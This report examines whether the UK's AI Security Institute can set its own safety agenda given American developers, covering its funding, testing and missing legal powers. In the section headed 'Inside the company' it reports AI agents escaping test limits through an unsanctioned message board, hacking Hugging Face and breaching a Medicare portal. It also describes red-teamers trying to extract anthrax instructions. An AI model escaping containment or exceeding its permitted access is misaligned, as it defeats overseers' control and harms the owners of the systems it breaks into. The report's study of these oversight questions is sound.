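# Can the UK pursue its own AI safety agenda when the leading developers are American? The role of the AI Security Institute

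## What the AI Security Institute is and what independence would mean

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, and study how such models might help criminals and hostile states or escape human control. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

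Most of the models the AI Security Institute tests belong to American companies, which share them voluntarily and answer to the US government rather than the UK's. People therefore disagree about whether the UK can have its own AI safety policy. Part of the disagreement is about the word "own", which can refer to at least three different freedoms.

### Frontier models and the companies that make them

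A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write essays, program, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer, whereas older systems did a single job, such as reading X-rays. Because models keep improving, one that counted as frontier in 2023 is ordinary now.

The best-known developers, OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), all have their headquarters in California. China also has strong developers, including DeepSeek. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that American and Chinese firms develop most of the most advanced models, and that those firms lie outside the UK's jurisdiction.

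Google DeepMind, the frontier laboratory that builds Gemini, is a partial exception. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and its headquarters stayed there after Google bought it in 2014. British law applies to its offices and London staff in a way that it does not apply to a laboratory in San Francisco. But its owner is Alphabet, Google's American parent company, which controls its budget and the products that use Gemini.

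### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a taskforce on the new models and gave it an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. Sunak also announced that the leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. Most of the institute's work since then on unreleased models has depended on similar promises.

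The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting. In November the government also turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

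Ministers set out the mandate in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. Its first evaluations would cover four areas:

- abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in hacking or acquiring weapons;
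- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democratic institutions;
- how well a system's safeguards hold up against people trying to break them;
- loss of control, meaning models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist correction.

DSIT gave two reasons for the state to do this work itself. First, most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and no outsider could verify the results. Second, some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments hold. A company cannot easily get tests of this kind from a private tester.

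The new body grew quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reported more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. The institute had also released Inspect, a free software framework for testing AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, now use Inspect.

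### The change of name in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, announced in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He explained the change to Parliament ten days later in a written statement, recorded in the Lords as *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). Kyle wrote that the team's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Other parts of DSIT handled those issues.

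Kyle added crime to the institute's concerns, naming fraud and child sexual abuse alongside chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. He set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and tied the institute more closely to the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the security community.

Kyle was only partly right to present the new name as a better label for what the team had always done, because the institute also lost part of its remit. The 2023 mandate had included testing for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Jackson (2025) recalled in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* that the government had launched the institute to explore every risk from social harms to a complete loss of control.

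The institute dropped less of its earlier work than its new name suggests. Kyle warned in the same statement that danger might come from the models themselves, and the institute kept loss of control in its programme. Its listed research areas still include alignment (whether a model reliably behaves as its makers intend), control (how to oversee one that does not) and the use of AI to sway people's opinions, which previously came under its heading on society.

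Critics thought the change was more significant. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, pointed out that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an adversary, and warned that the focus could narrow dangerously. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, objected to the new military partnership, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards AI for defence.

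Jackson grouped the name change with other British moves towards the American position. That same week, the UK had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation". The British government denied that its refusal had any link to the United States. The timing suggests American influence but does not prove it. Labour had published a plan for economic growth through AI a month earlier, which gave ministers domestic reasons to sound less worried about AI. The UK also renamed its institute before the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

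### Where it sits and who runs it

Andy Burnham's government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute moved to that department, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive overall strategy, separate from the 2023 taskforce of the same name.

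The move brought the institute closer to power. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that on 30 November 2026 Burnham had the institute publish a letter briefing him on the growing risks, and promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies. The move also showed how easily a prime minister can change the institute. No Act of Parliament created it, so a prime minister can relocate, rename or close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

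The institute's leadership has changed often. Oliver Ilott ran it until 2025, when Adam Beaumont took over as interim director. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* presented his appointment as further evidence of a turn to national security. He returned to GCHQ in summer 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported the appointment of Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer.

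The institute now describes de Zoete and Burnikell as its directors, as in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete advised Sunak on AI and led the work on the Bletchley summit and the founding of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the original taskforce. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, was both chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until she gave up those posts at the end of September. Her role from then on is vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

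### Staff and money

The Institute's technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by the spring of 2026. DSIT reported in its latest annual accounts that the staff had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. They also have priority access to the government's AI supercomputers, so they can run large experiments without renting machines from the companies they examine.

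After the first £100 million, the clearest yearly figures are in DSIT's published research budget, which lists £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029–30. Those four years add up to the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025. The plan was a small cut followed by a freeze, while the models were improving very fast.

Even so, the institute is well funded for such a body. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its public backing at £360 million and CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $10 million. The £360 million covers several years, but at £60 million a year the institute still has several times CAISI's funding.

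The Budget of 28 October 2026 added to this, by less than the headlines implied. Burnham later said that it had put "another £500 million" behind testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, gave the separate items on the day:

| Budget item | £ million |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 |
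| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Centre for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield, using AI for cyber defence | 60 |
| Unit for detecting and responding to rogue AI agents | 40 |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities | 24 |
| Sum of these items | 479 |

The sum comes close to £500 million only if biosecurity is included. The institute's share is £120 million, about a quarter. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns this money to research and the development of technical standards as well as testing. The £120 million is equal to two years of the institute's planned budget.

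### What the law lets it do

DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator" and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Neither point has changed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that, as of November 2026, the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and would need legislation to acquire that power.

Labour had planned an AI bill that, according to Jackson, would have turned the institute into an arm's-length body, at some distance from ministers. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The MPs said voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

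### How a pre-release test works

Testing depends on access agreements, which DSIT said the institute had secured with the major frontier developers. The developer gives the institute's testers access to a version of a new model, usually some days or weeks before launch. Nothing compels the developer to do this, so it can also decide how long the testers get, which version they see, and whether they may examine the model with some safeguards switched off.

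The testers then try to find out what the model can do. Much of this is automated. Inspect gives the model a series of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, records each step and scores the outcome. Testers may also give a model extra tools, because a model with the right software can do far more than one that only answers questions. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* reports that the British and American institutes gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet programs for analysing biological data when they jointly tested it in 2024.

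Other testers attack the safeguards. A New York Times reporter watched one such session in May 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the report as carried by The Star, describes four experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot declines, they turn to an algorithm they have built for the purpose. The first kind of test measures what a model can do, and this kind measures how hard it is for a stranger to get the model to do it, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other.

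The institute gives its findings to the developer, which can fix flaws before launch. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described this to Computer Weekly as the purpose of the work. The institute also briefs ministers and publishes some results. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from general release because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings on the model six days after the announcement.

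The developer reads the findings and decides for itself whether to launch. No one gives the model a pass or a fail. DSIT ruled that out at the start and warned that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do.

### Three kinds of independence

Independence of agenda is the UK's freedom to choose which AI risks it studies and what it says about them. Kyle, for example, set up the criminal misuse team to research fraud and child sexual abuse without needing any company or foreign government to agree. But this freedom can gradually weaken even if nobody gives an order. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to word its findings gently, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when it had done so.

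Independence of access is the ability to examine models without the consent of a company or a foreign government. The UK has it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The AI Security Institute needed no permission to test two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for hacking ability. It found them level with closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. But the newest capabilities appear first in closed models, which the institute can examine only with consent. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, and it did so because Anthropic chose to grant it.

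Independence of enforcement is the ability to make a developer act on what the UK finds. Suppose the institute discovered that an unreleased model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer decided to launch it anyway. The institute could warn the company, ministers and the public, but it could not delay the launch. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps in the British framework.

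A country can have one of these freedoms and lack the others, which is why two well-informed people can disagree about whether the same institute is independent. The freedoms also depend on each other. Freedom to choose a research topic is worth less without access to the models needed to study it, and a power to halt a launch is hard to use well if nobody in government has examined the model.

### American companies and the American government

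"American influence" covers two different actors. Companies have influence because they own the models, the technical knowledge and a good deal of money. For example, the government is putting £100 million into the biosecurity laboratory in the October Budget, and HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would support it with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits surely cost the companies less than their face value, but at face value, two firms whose models the institute tests may contribute twice as much to a British security laboratory as the British state does.

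The US government's influence comes from its authority over the American developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to hold back new models from the institute until American agencies had done their own reviews, and that the institute regained access after 17 days. The institute had not fallen out with the developers, and no British gift or courtesy to them would have prevented the interruption.

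American developers and the US government may disagree about British testing. A company may want British testers to see its model when Washington objects, or it may prefer to withhold the model when Washington has no objection. A British law might oblige a reluctant company to hand over a model. But if the US government had told a willing company to refuse, the same law would leave the company with conflicting orders, and the UK would then have to settle the matter with Washington.

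## The view that expertise and voluntary cooperation give the UK influence

Conservative and Labour governments have both acted on the belief that the UK can influence American developers without having power over them. The argument is that a government must understand a technology to make good policy about it, so it hires people who do. Developers find those people useful and give them access. The testers then learn things that no law could have made a company disclose, and what they learn changes both the models and government policy. On this view, the institute's lack of legal powers is part of the reason it works.

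### Understanding before rules

When it founded the institute, DSIT wrote that governments would make effective policy on AI only if they understood the technology better. Kyle similarly argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the more the government understood the risks, the better it could work with companies to address them. He could tell developers, for example, that the institute had found that attackers could get round the safeguards of every model it had tested.

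The fullest recent statement of this view is an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), which compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The government then appointed four inspectors to cover thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people takes institutions with deep expertise as well as new laws.

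The comparison with the inspectors is a good argument for expertise but a poor one for doing without powers, because the Act that created them also gave them the right to enter a mill without its owner's permission. The institute has no such right over a developer. Narayan did not claim that powers were useless, and in the same speech he promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

### Regulation at the point of use

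Ministers have usually said that existing regulators should govern AI where it is used. Nobody licenses the underlying model, but a bank that uses one to decide on loans answers to the financial regulator, and an employer that uses one to sift job applications must obey equality law.

MPs and peers have repeatedly questioned ministers about this view. In July 2025, one asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. According to UK Parliament records, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave the same answer that October when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and the records show that she described the institute as committed to "rigorous, scientific research".

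The government faced the hardest version of the question in January 2026, when it was asked what it could do to delay or ban a model that the institute had judged a serious risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Narayan (2026), in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence*, again cited regulation at the point of use and the powers in sectoral laws. These don't fit the case well, because sectoral laws suit a bank or a hospital, which has a regulator and something to lose. Someone using a chatbot to make a weapon has neither, and by the point of use it may be too late to help. In October Narayan spoke to the developers directly. Carrillo (2026), in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*, quotes him telling them not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, though he had no power to order this.

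However, ministers apply the doctrine to "most" AI systems or "the vast majority", which leaves room for exceptions, and they have already made one. In a February 2026 answer, Narayan (2026) pointed to new offences that would criminalise AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, which cover the tool as well as what people do with it. He added that the government would act where evidence showed a need for further measures.

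The institute's job is to gather that evidence. Narayan told a parliamentary committee that the institute complements the regulators with a deeper understanding of models before deployment, and that it often speaks to Ofcom, the communications and online safety regulator, according to UK Parliament. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in the Commons in May 2026 he listed the institute's expertise first among the government's measures for responsible AI, ahead of a private testing industry and regulation at the point of use.

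### Why developers let the institute in

The institute offers developers its own demanding tests as well as ones that draw on the state's secret knowledge. News Times describes one in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. A company that learns of a dangerous ability this way can deal with it before customers or criminals find it.

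The testers also need the respect of the developers' engineers. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* (2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reports that hiring leading staff from Google DeepMind and other laboratories helped the institute build trust with the companies. Speaking to CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, attributed its success to early political will, freedom to operate, money and talent, without mentioning legal powers.

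Ministers imply, more often than they explain, that the institute learns things no law could make companies disclose. The reasoning is roughly that a company showing an unreleased model to a regulator may be handing over evidence for a fine or a ban, so its lawyers have good reason to limit what the regulator sees. The institute can impose neither penalty, so an engineer can mention a weakness the company has not yet fixed, or a worry that nobody has written down. A law can require a company to produce a model or a document, but it is much harder to make people share their doubts.

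Aviation offers some support for this. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. But the Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, set up the scheme with NASA and promised not to use the reports against pilots, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. Pilots are candid with NASA partly because the regulator backs the scheme and has offered them protection. The example suggests that a body without powers can learn more than a regulator, though a country may still need the regulator.

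### The honest broker

Supporters of the present model see an advantage in the UK being neither the United States nor China. CEPA observes that governments around the world do not want to depend on the companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. It concludes that, for the next AI crisis, "the best place to conduct such a review is in London".

Events in Washington have strengthened this case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Other governments, such as Japan's or Brazil's, now have few places to find a published, official and technically competent opinion of an American model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute's talent and its origin outside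 both AI superpowers make it "uniquely placed to play an honest broker role", above all on highly technical questions. Burnham drew on the same idea on 30 November when, according to the Prime Minister's Office, he offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

Although the UK is not a superpower, it is not neutral between the United States and China. CEPA quotes Bradley calling the partnership with the US government "very robust", and attributes its strength to the UK's place in the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. Membership may reassure the US government that the UK will protect its secrets, but it also gives China a reason to be suspicious. Bradley can imagine the institute warning China about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. That is plausible for a danger both sides fear, but much less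 so for a routine dispute about whose model is safer. The UK therefore looks best placed to act as a broker among American allies, which trust it but may not want to rely on the United States.

CEPA's article should also be read with some care because its author held a Google Public Policy Fellowship, and Google is one of the companies whose models the institute tests. Bradley himself doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

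### How to test the view

Developers have little reason to refuse the institute access to their models when relations are good and a test delays them by a few days. Whether expertise brings influence is better judged by what they do when a launch is urgent, a rival is close behind or the US government objects. If they value what they learn from the institute, they should keep sharing models then too, and should push to resume if somebody stops them.

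The institute's findings should also lead to changes. Narayan (2026), in an April answer also headed *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that they lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, and CEPA cites weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that the institute found and that were fixed before release. A developer that delays a profitable launch because of the institute's findings gives much better evidence of British influence than one that closes a loophole in an afternoon. The quick fix is useful, but it costs the developer almost nothing, and the developer might have made it for any competent tester.

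The same distinction applies to policy. Ministers often say they listen to the institute. One told the Lords in January 2026 that the government took its advice "very seriously", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, but then repeated the standard position that AI should be regulated at the point of use. Burnham went further in November, when he read the institute's warnings aloud to MPs and said it had helped prompt his call for global guardrails, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute plainly influenced what the prime minister said, but for this view to hold, it must also influence what the government does.

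### If a developer stops cooperating

Companies that cooperate voluntarily can stop doing so. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of the gaps in British policy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, write that the goodwill it relies on is "no longer certain". The institute's expertise gives developers a reason to cooperate, but commercial or political reasons not to can outweigh it.

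Ministers can reply that the institute has kept its access under serious pressure. After the White House asked developers in September 2026 to hold back models, the UK government worked with the laboratories and the US government to preserve that access. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that this effort ran from the King's gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House, in Scotland, to talks at the United Nations in New York. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This supports the view, but Narayan was describing a diplomatic campaign in which he had to persuade the US government as well as the companies. The institute's reputation may have made his task easier, though this is hard for an outsider to know.

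The government has also kept legislation as an option. In August, Narayan told Reuters that the UK's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and shared only with the United States, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. He said he would look at regulation if it became a better way to secure testing, and that public safety mattered more to him than "obsessing only with the mechanism". In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was considering the full range of possible interventions.

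The threat of legislation can keep companies cooperative even if Parliament never passes a law, provided they believe the threat. They have some reason to doubt it, because Labour's planned AI bill has still not become law. If Parliament did make testing compulsory, the law would secure the institute's access to models, but companies might become less candid with the institute, and supporters of the voluntary approach value that candour.

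### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri believe that expertise brings influence, but they doubt that it will continue to bring privileged access. They therefore want the institute to do more work that does not depend on early access to models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose building up the British assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for those who buy or rely on them. They want the institute to help carry out the UK government's plans for the industry, set out in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The institute could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into the industry's common standard, which would cut costs for new firms. It could also help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, where the state may want only domestic firms to do the work. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that vouches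 for testers and certifiers, could then accredit the firms that meet these requirements.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the industry already provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and that the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This forecast implies extraordinary growth and comes from a government that is promoting the industry, but the argument for independence does not depend on it. A British hospital or electricity company can make testing a condition of buying an AI product, so testers would gain access through the customer's bargaining power. The drawback is that such tests cover products already on sale, whereas the institute's early access lets it find dangers before anyone can exploit them.

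Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose research on verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims independently. For example, an inspector might use measurements from the chips in a data centre to confirm how much computing power a company had used to train a model. They suggest work on identifying AI agents and tracing their actions as well. The institute would share the research with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious and risky science. In the October statement, Narayan similarly promised to explore how British expertise in hardware could help.

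The blogger tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, presents this as a repeat of the decision to found the institute early. According to the post, that decision gave the UK international leverage, including access to Mythos, and helped its AI industry grow. The post also mentions the sale of Faculty AI, a London company that had worked with the institute, to Accenture for about $1 billion. Faculty was an established business long before the institute existed, so its sale is weak evidence of the institute's value, and access to Mythos is much stronger evidence.

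Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that supporting an industry would take the institute beyond its remit as a research body, which would need a deliberate political decision. They also accept that new duties could overstretch the technical staff on whom everything else depends. British researchers can invent a measuring device for verification without anyone's permission, but they cannot install it in an American data centre unless the owner agrees or the US government requires it. Verification research would be most useful if governments agreed on limits to AI development, because they would then need a way to check that everyone was keeping to them.

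## The view that only legal powers would make the UK independent

Most critics of the voluntary approach admire the institute but complain that it can only advise. When it and a developer disagree about whether a model is dangerous, the developer's opinion prevails. In October 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies "to assess and manage the risks they may pose". The institute gives the UK its own assessment of the risks, but managing them is still up to the companies, and the critics want a law to change that.

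MPs made the fullest case for legal powers in *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee has eleven members from three parties. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing five weeks earlier, at which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before questioning the institute and senior officials.

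The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it. But they concluded that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. They also argued that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, but that people and businesses will not adopt what they do not trust. The £38 billion is an estimate of what AI might contribute in total, and it doesn't isolate the share that depends on regulation. A clumsy law could also slow adoption.

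### Before a model comes out

The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. The first is that the UK has not defined acceptable harm or set thresholds for risk. If the institute found that a model made a novice slightly more likely to succeed in producing a dangerous virus, there would be no British rule for judging whether that increase was too large. Developers set their own thresholds, and a regulator without any would have to argue each case from scratch.

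Other gaps limit what the state can find out before a model is released. Officials have no statutory power to demand access to a model that a developer would rather not share. Developers also don't have to provide evidence of safety before release. Requiring it would make them show that their models were safe enough, whereas now the institute has to find the dangers, and its staff cannot check every model for every danger.

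British law already puts the burden of showing that operations are safe on offshore oil companies. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, the government made operators write a "safety case" for each installation, a reasoned argument that they have identified the major hazards and controlled them. The regulator must accept the case before the installation can operate. Piper Alpha's operator was American-owned, so imposing such a duty on an American business would not be new for the UK.

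The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a developer's safety case would rest on much weaker evidence, because nobody can yet calculate how a frontier model will behave the way an engineer can for a steel structure in a storm. Second, an AI developer can train a model in California and sell it to British customers over the internet, whereas an oil company has to come to the North Sea to drill there.

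The committee also found that nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims. Access to a model solves only part of this problem, because many claims are about the company's procedures, such as who can use an unreleased model and how the company monitors it. Byrne, who chairs the committee, complained when questioning Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne). A company may have good reasons to redact evidence, such as to protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers. But outsiders can't judge its safety claims properly when the company chooses which evidence they see.

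### Inside the company

Testing before release doesn't cover every danger, because AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the incident in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

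Byrne's committee identified a separate gap in the controls on how companies train, contain and internally use their models. A law that applied only when a product reached British customers would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. To fill the gap, the UK would have to regulate how companies run their own laboratories, which is easier with Google DeepMind's offices in London than with OpenAI's in San Francisco.

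The committee also found no mandatory incident reporting. An Australian case shows the purpose of such a duty. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government has since proposed an AI safety regulator, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

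Australian officials had no warning from the company until September. A prompt report would have let them check which records the agent had reached, look for similar intrusions and alert other countries that used the same agents, even if the breach did little damage. The UK would have been no better placed, since no British law requires a developer to report such an incident.

A duty to report also has to fall on the right company. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. But the victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was. The developer has the agent's logs, but it can report only what it has noticed, so a duty on developers would achieve little unless the law also made them monitor their agents.

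The committee's concern about whistleblowers follows from this. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored a warning or failed to report an incident. The October hearing depended on people who had already resigned. Better legal protection would let employees speak before they leave, when the information is fresh and the company can still change course. British employment law would help staff in London most, because an engineer in California would look first to American law.

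### Stopping a release and paying for harm

Of the missing powers, the power to restrict or halt deployment most clearly separates control from advice. A regulator with this power might delay a launch while tests continued, allow a model only for approved users, or make the company withdraw it from British customers. The milder options matter because officials who could only ban a model outright would hesitate to act on uncertain evidence.

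None of these orders would work on an open-weight model people had already downloaded. A company can switch off or repair a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies from thousands of other people's computers. The committee therefore called for stronger safeguards before "irreversible release". It observed that Chinese developers in particular are producing such models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control once released. The institute can examine these models freely after their release, but by then it is too late to stop it.

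The last gap is in the rules on liability and redress, which determine who pays when a system causes harm. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have less power and money and are worse placed to spot the risks. A British council that buys an American company's model could have to pay for a fault that only the developer could have found. Stronger liability for developers would give them a financial reason to be careful without requiring an official to approve each model. It would work better for harms such as discrimination or a botched decision than for a catastrophe, because no company could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

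### A general duty to prevent harm

The committee recommended combining five approaches: laws against known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together.

The duty to prevent harm answers the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate. Since 1974, British health and safety law has placed a general duty on employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, leaving them to work out what that means for a new machine. A similar duty on AI developers would apply to abilities that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. However, companies might face years of uncertainty before courts or a regulator settled what counts as reasonable.

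A government witness raised the objection in evidence to a parliamentary committee, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness said the government wanted to build expertise first and then regulate quickly where things went wrong, because "static forms of regulation" might not suit what was coming. Byrne's committee also thinks that regulation must become more flexible, but disagrees that this is a reason to wait.

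### The government's answer

By early December the government had published no formal reply to the committee. Burnham gave an informal one on 30 November, when he set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers (including rapid incident reports), independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested independent experts might work inside the laboratories. Byrne told him the principles echoed the committee's report.

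Burnham's requests overlap with the committee's proposals, particularly on incidents and verification. The committee wanted the companies to have duties, but the Prime Minister's Office wrote that Burnham had "asked" them to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's help with evaluation.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The government has set no timetable for a law. On 20 November it had responded to the human rights committee's call for comprehensive AI legislation by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

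Seeking international agreement first makes sense because a developer that faces the same rules everywhere has less to gain by avoiding the UK, and a British rule that copied an international one would be harder to portray as hostile to American business. But the United States belongs to the G20, so if Parliament waits for the group to agree, the US government can delay a British law by withholding its consent. For anyone who thinks independence requires legal powers, waiting therefore gives up that independence before the negotiations begin.

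### Rival designs

The most modest proposal is to put the institute on a statutory footing, as Labour's lapsed AI bill would have done. An Act could protect the institute from a prime minister who wanted to close it or change its findings, and could set out its duties to Parliament. Byrne (2026) complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request to meet. But a statutory footing would give the institute no new power over an American developer unless the Act also required companies to share their models.

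Parliament could add that obligation without turning the institute into a regulator. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has legal powers to obtain evidence but does not punish anyone. An institute set up the same way could demand a model and publish what it found, but it could not stop the model's release.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to go much further. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The regulator would cover the whole supply chain, so a foreign developer could face duties of its own even when a British company had deployed its system. The committee's examples are harms already happening to people, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. A regulator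 responsible for all of these might have little time for unreleased frontier models, unless Parliament gave it a specialist team.

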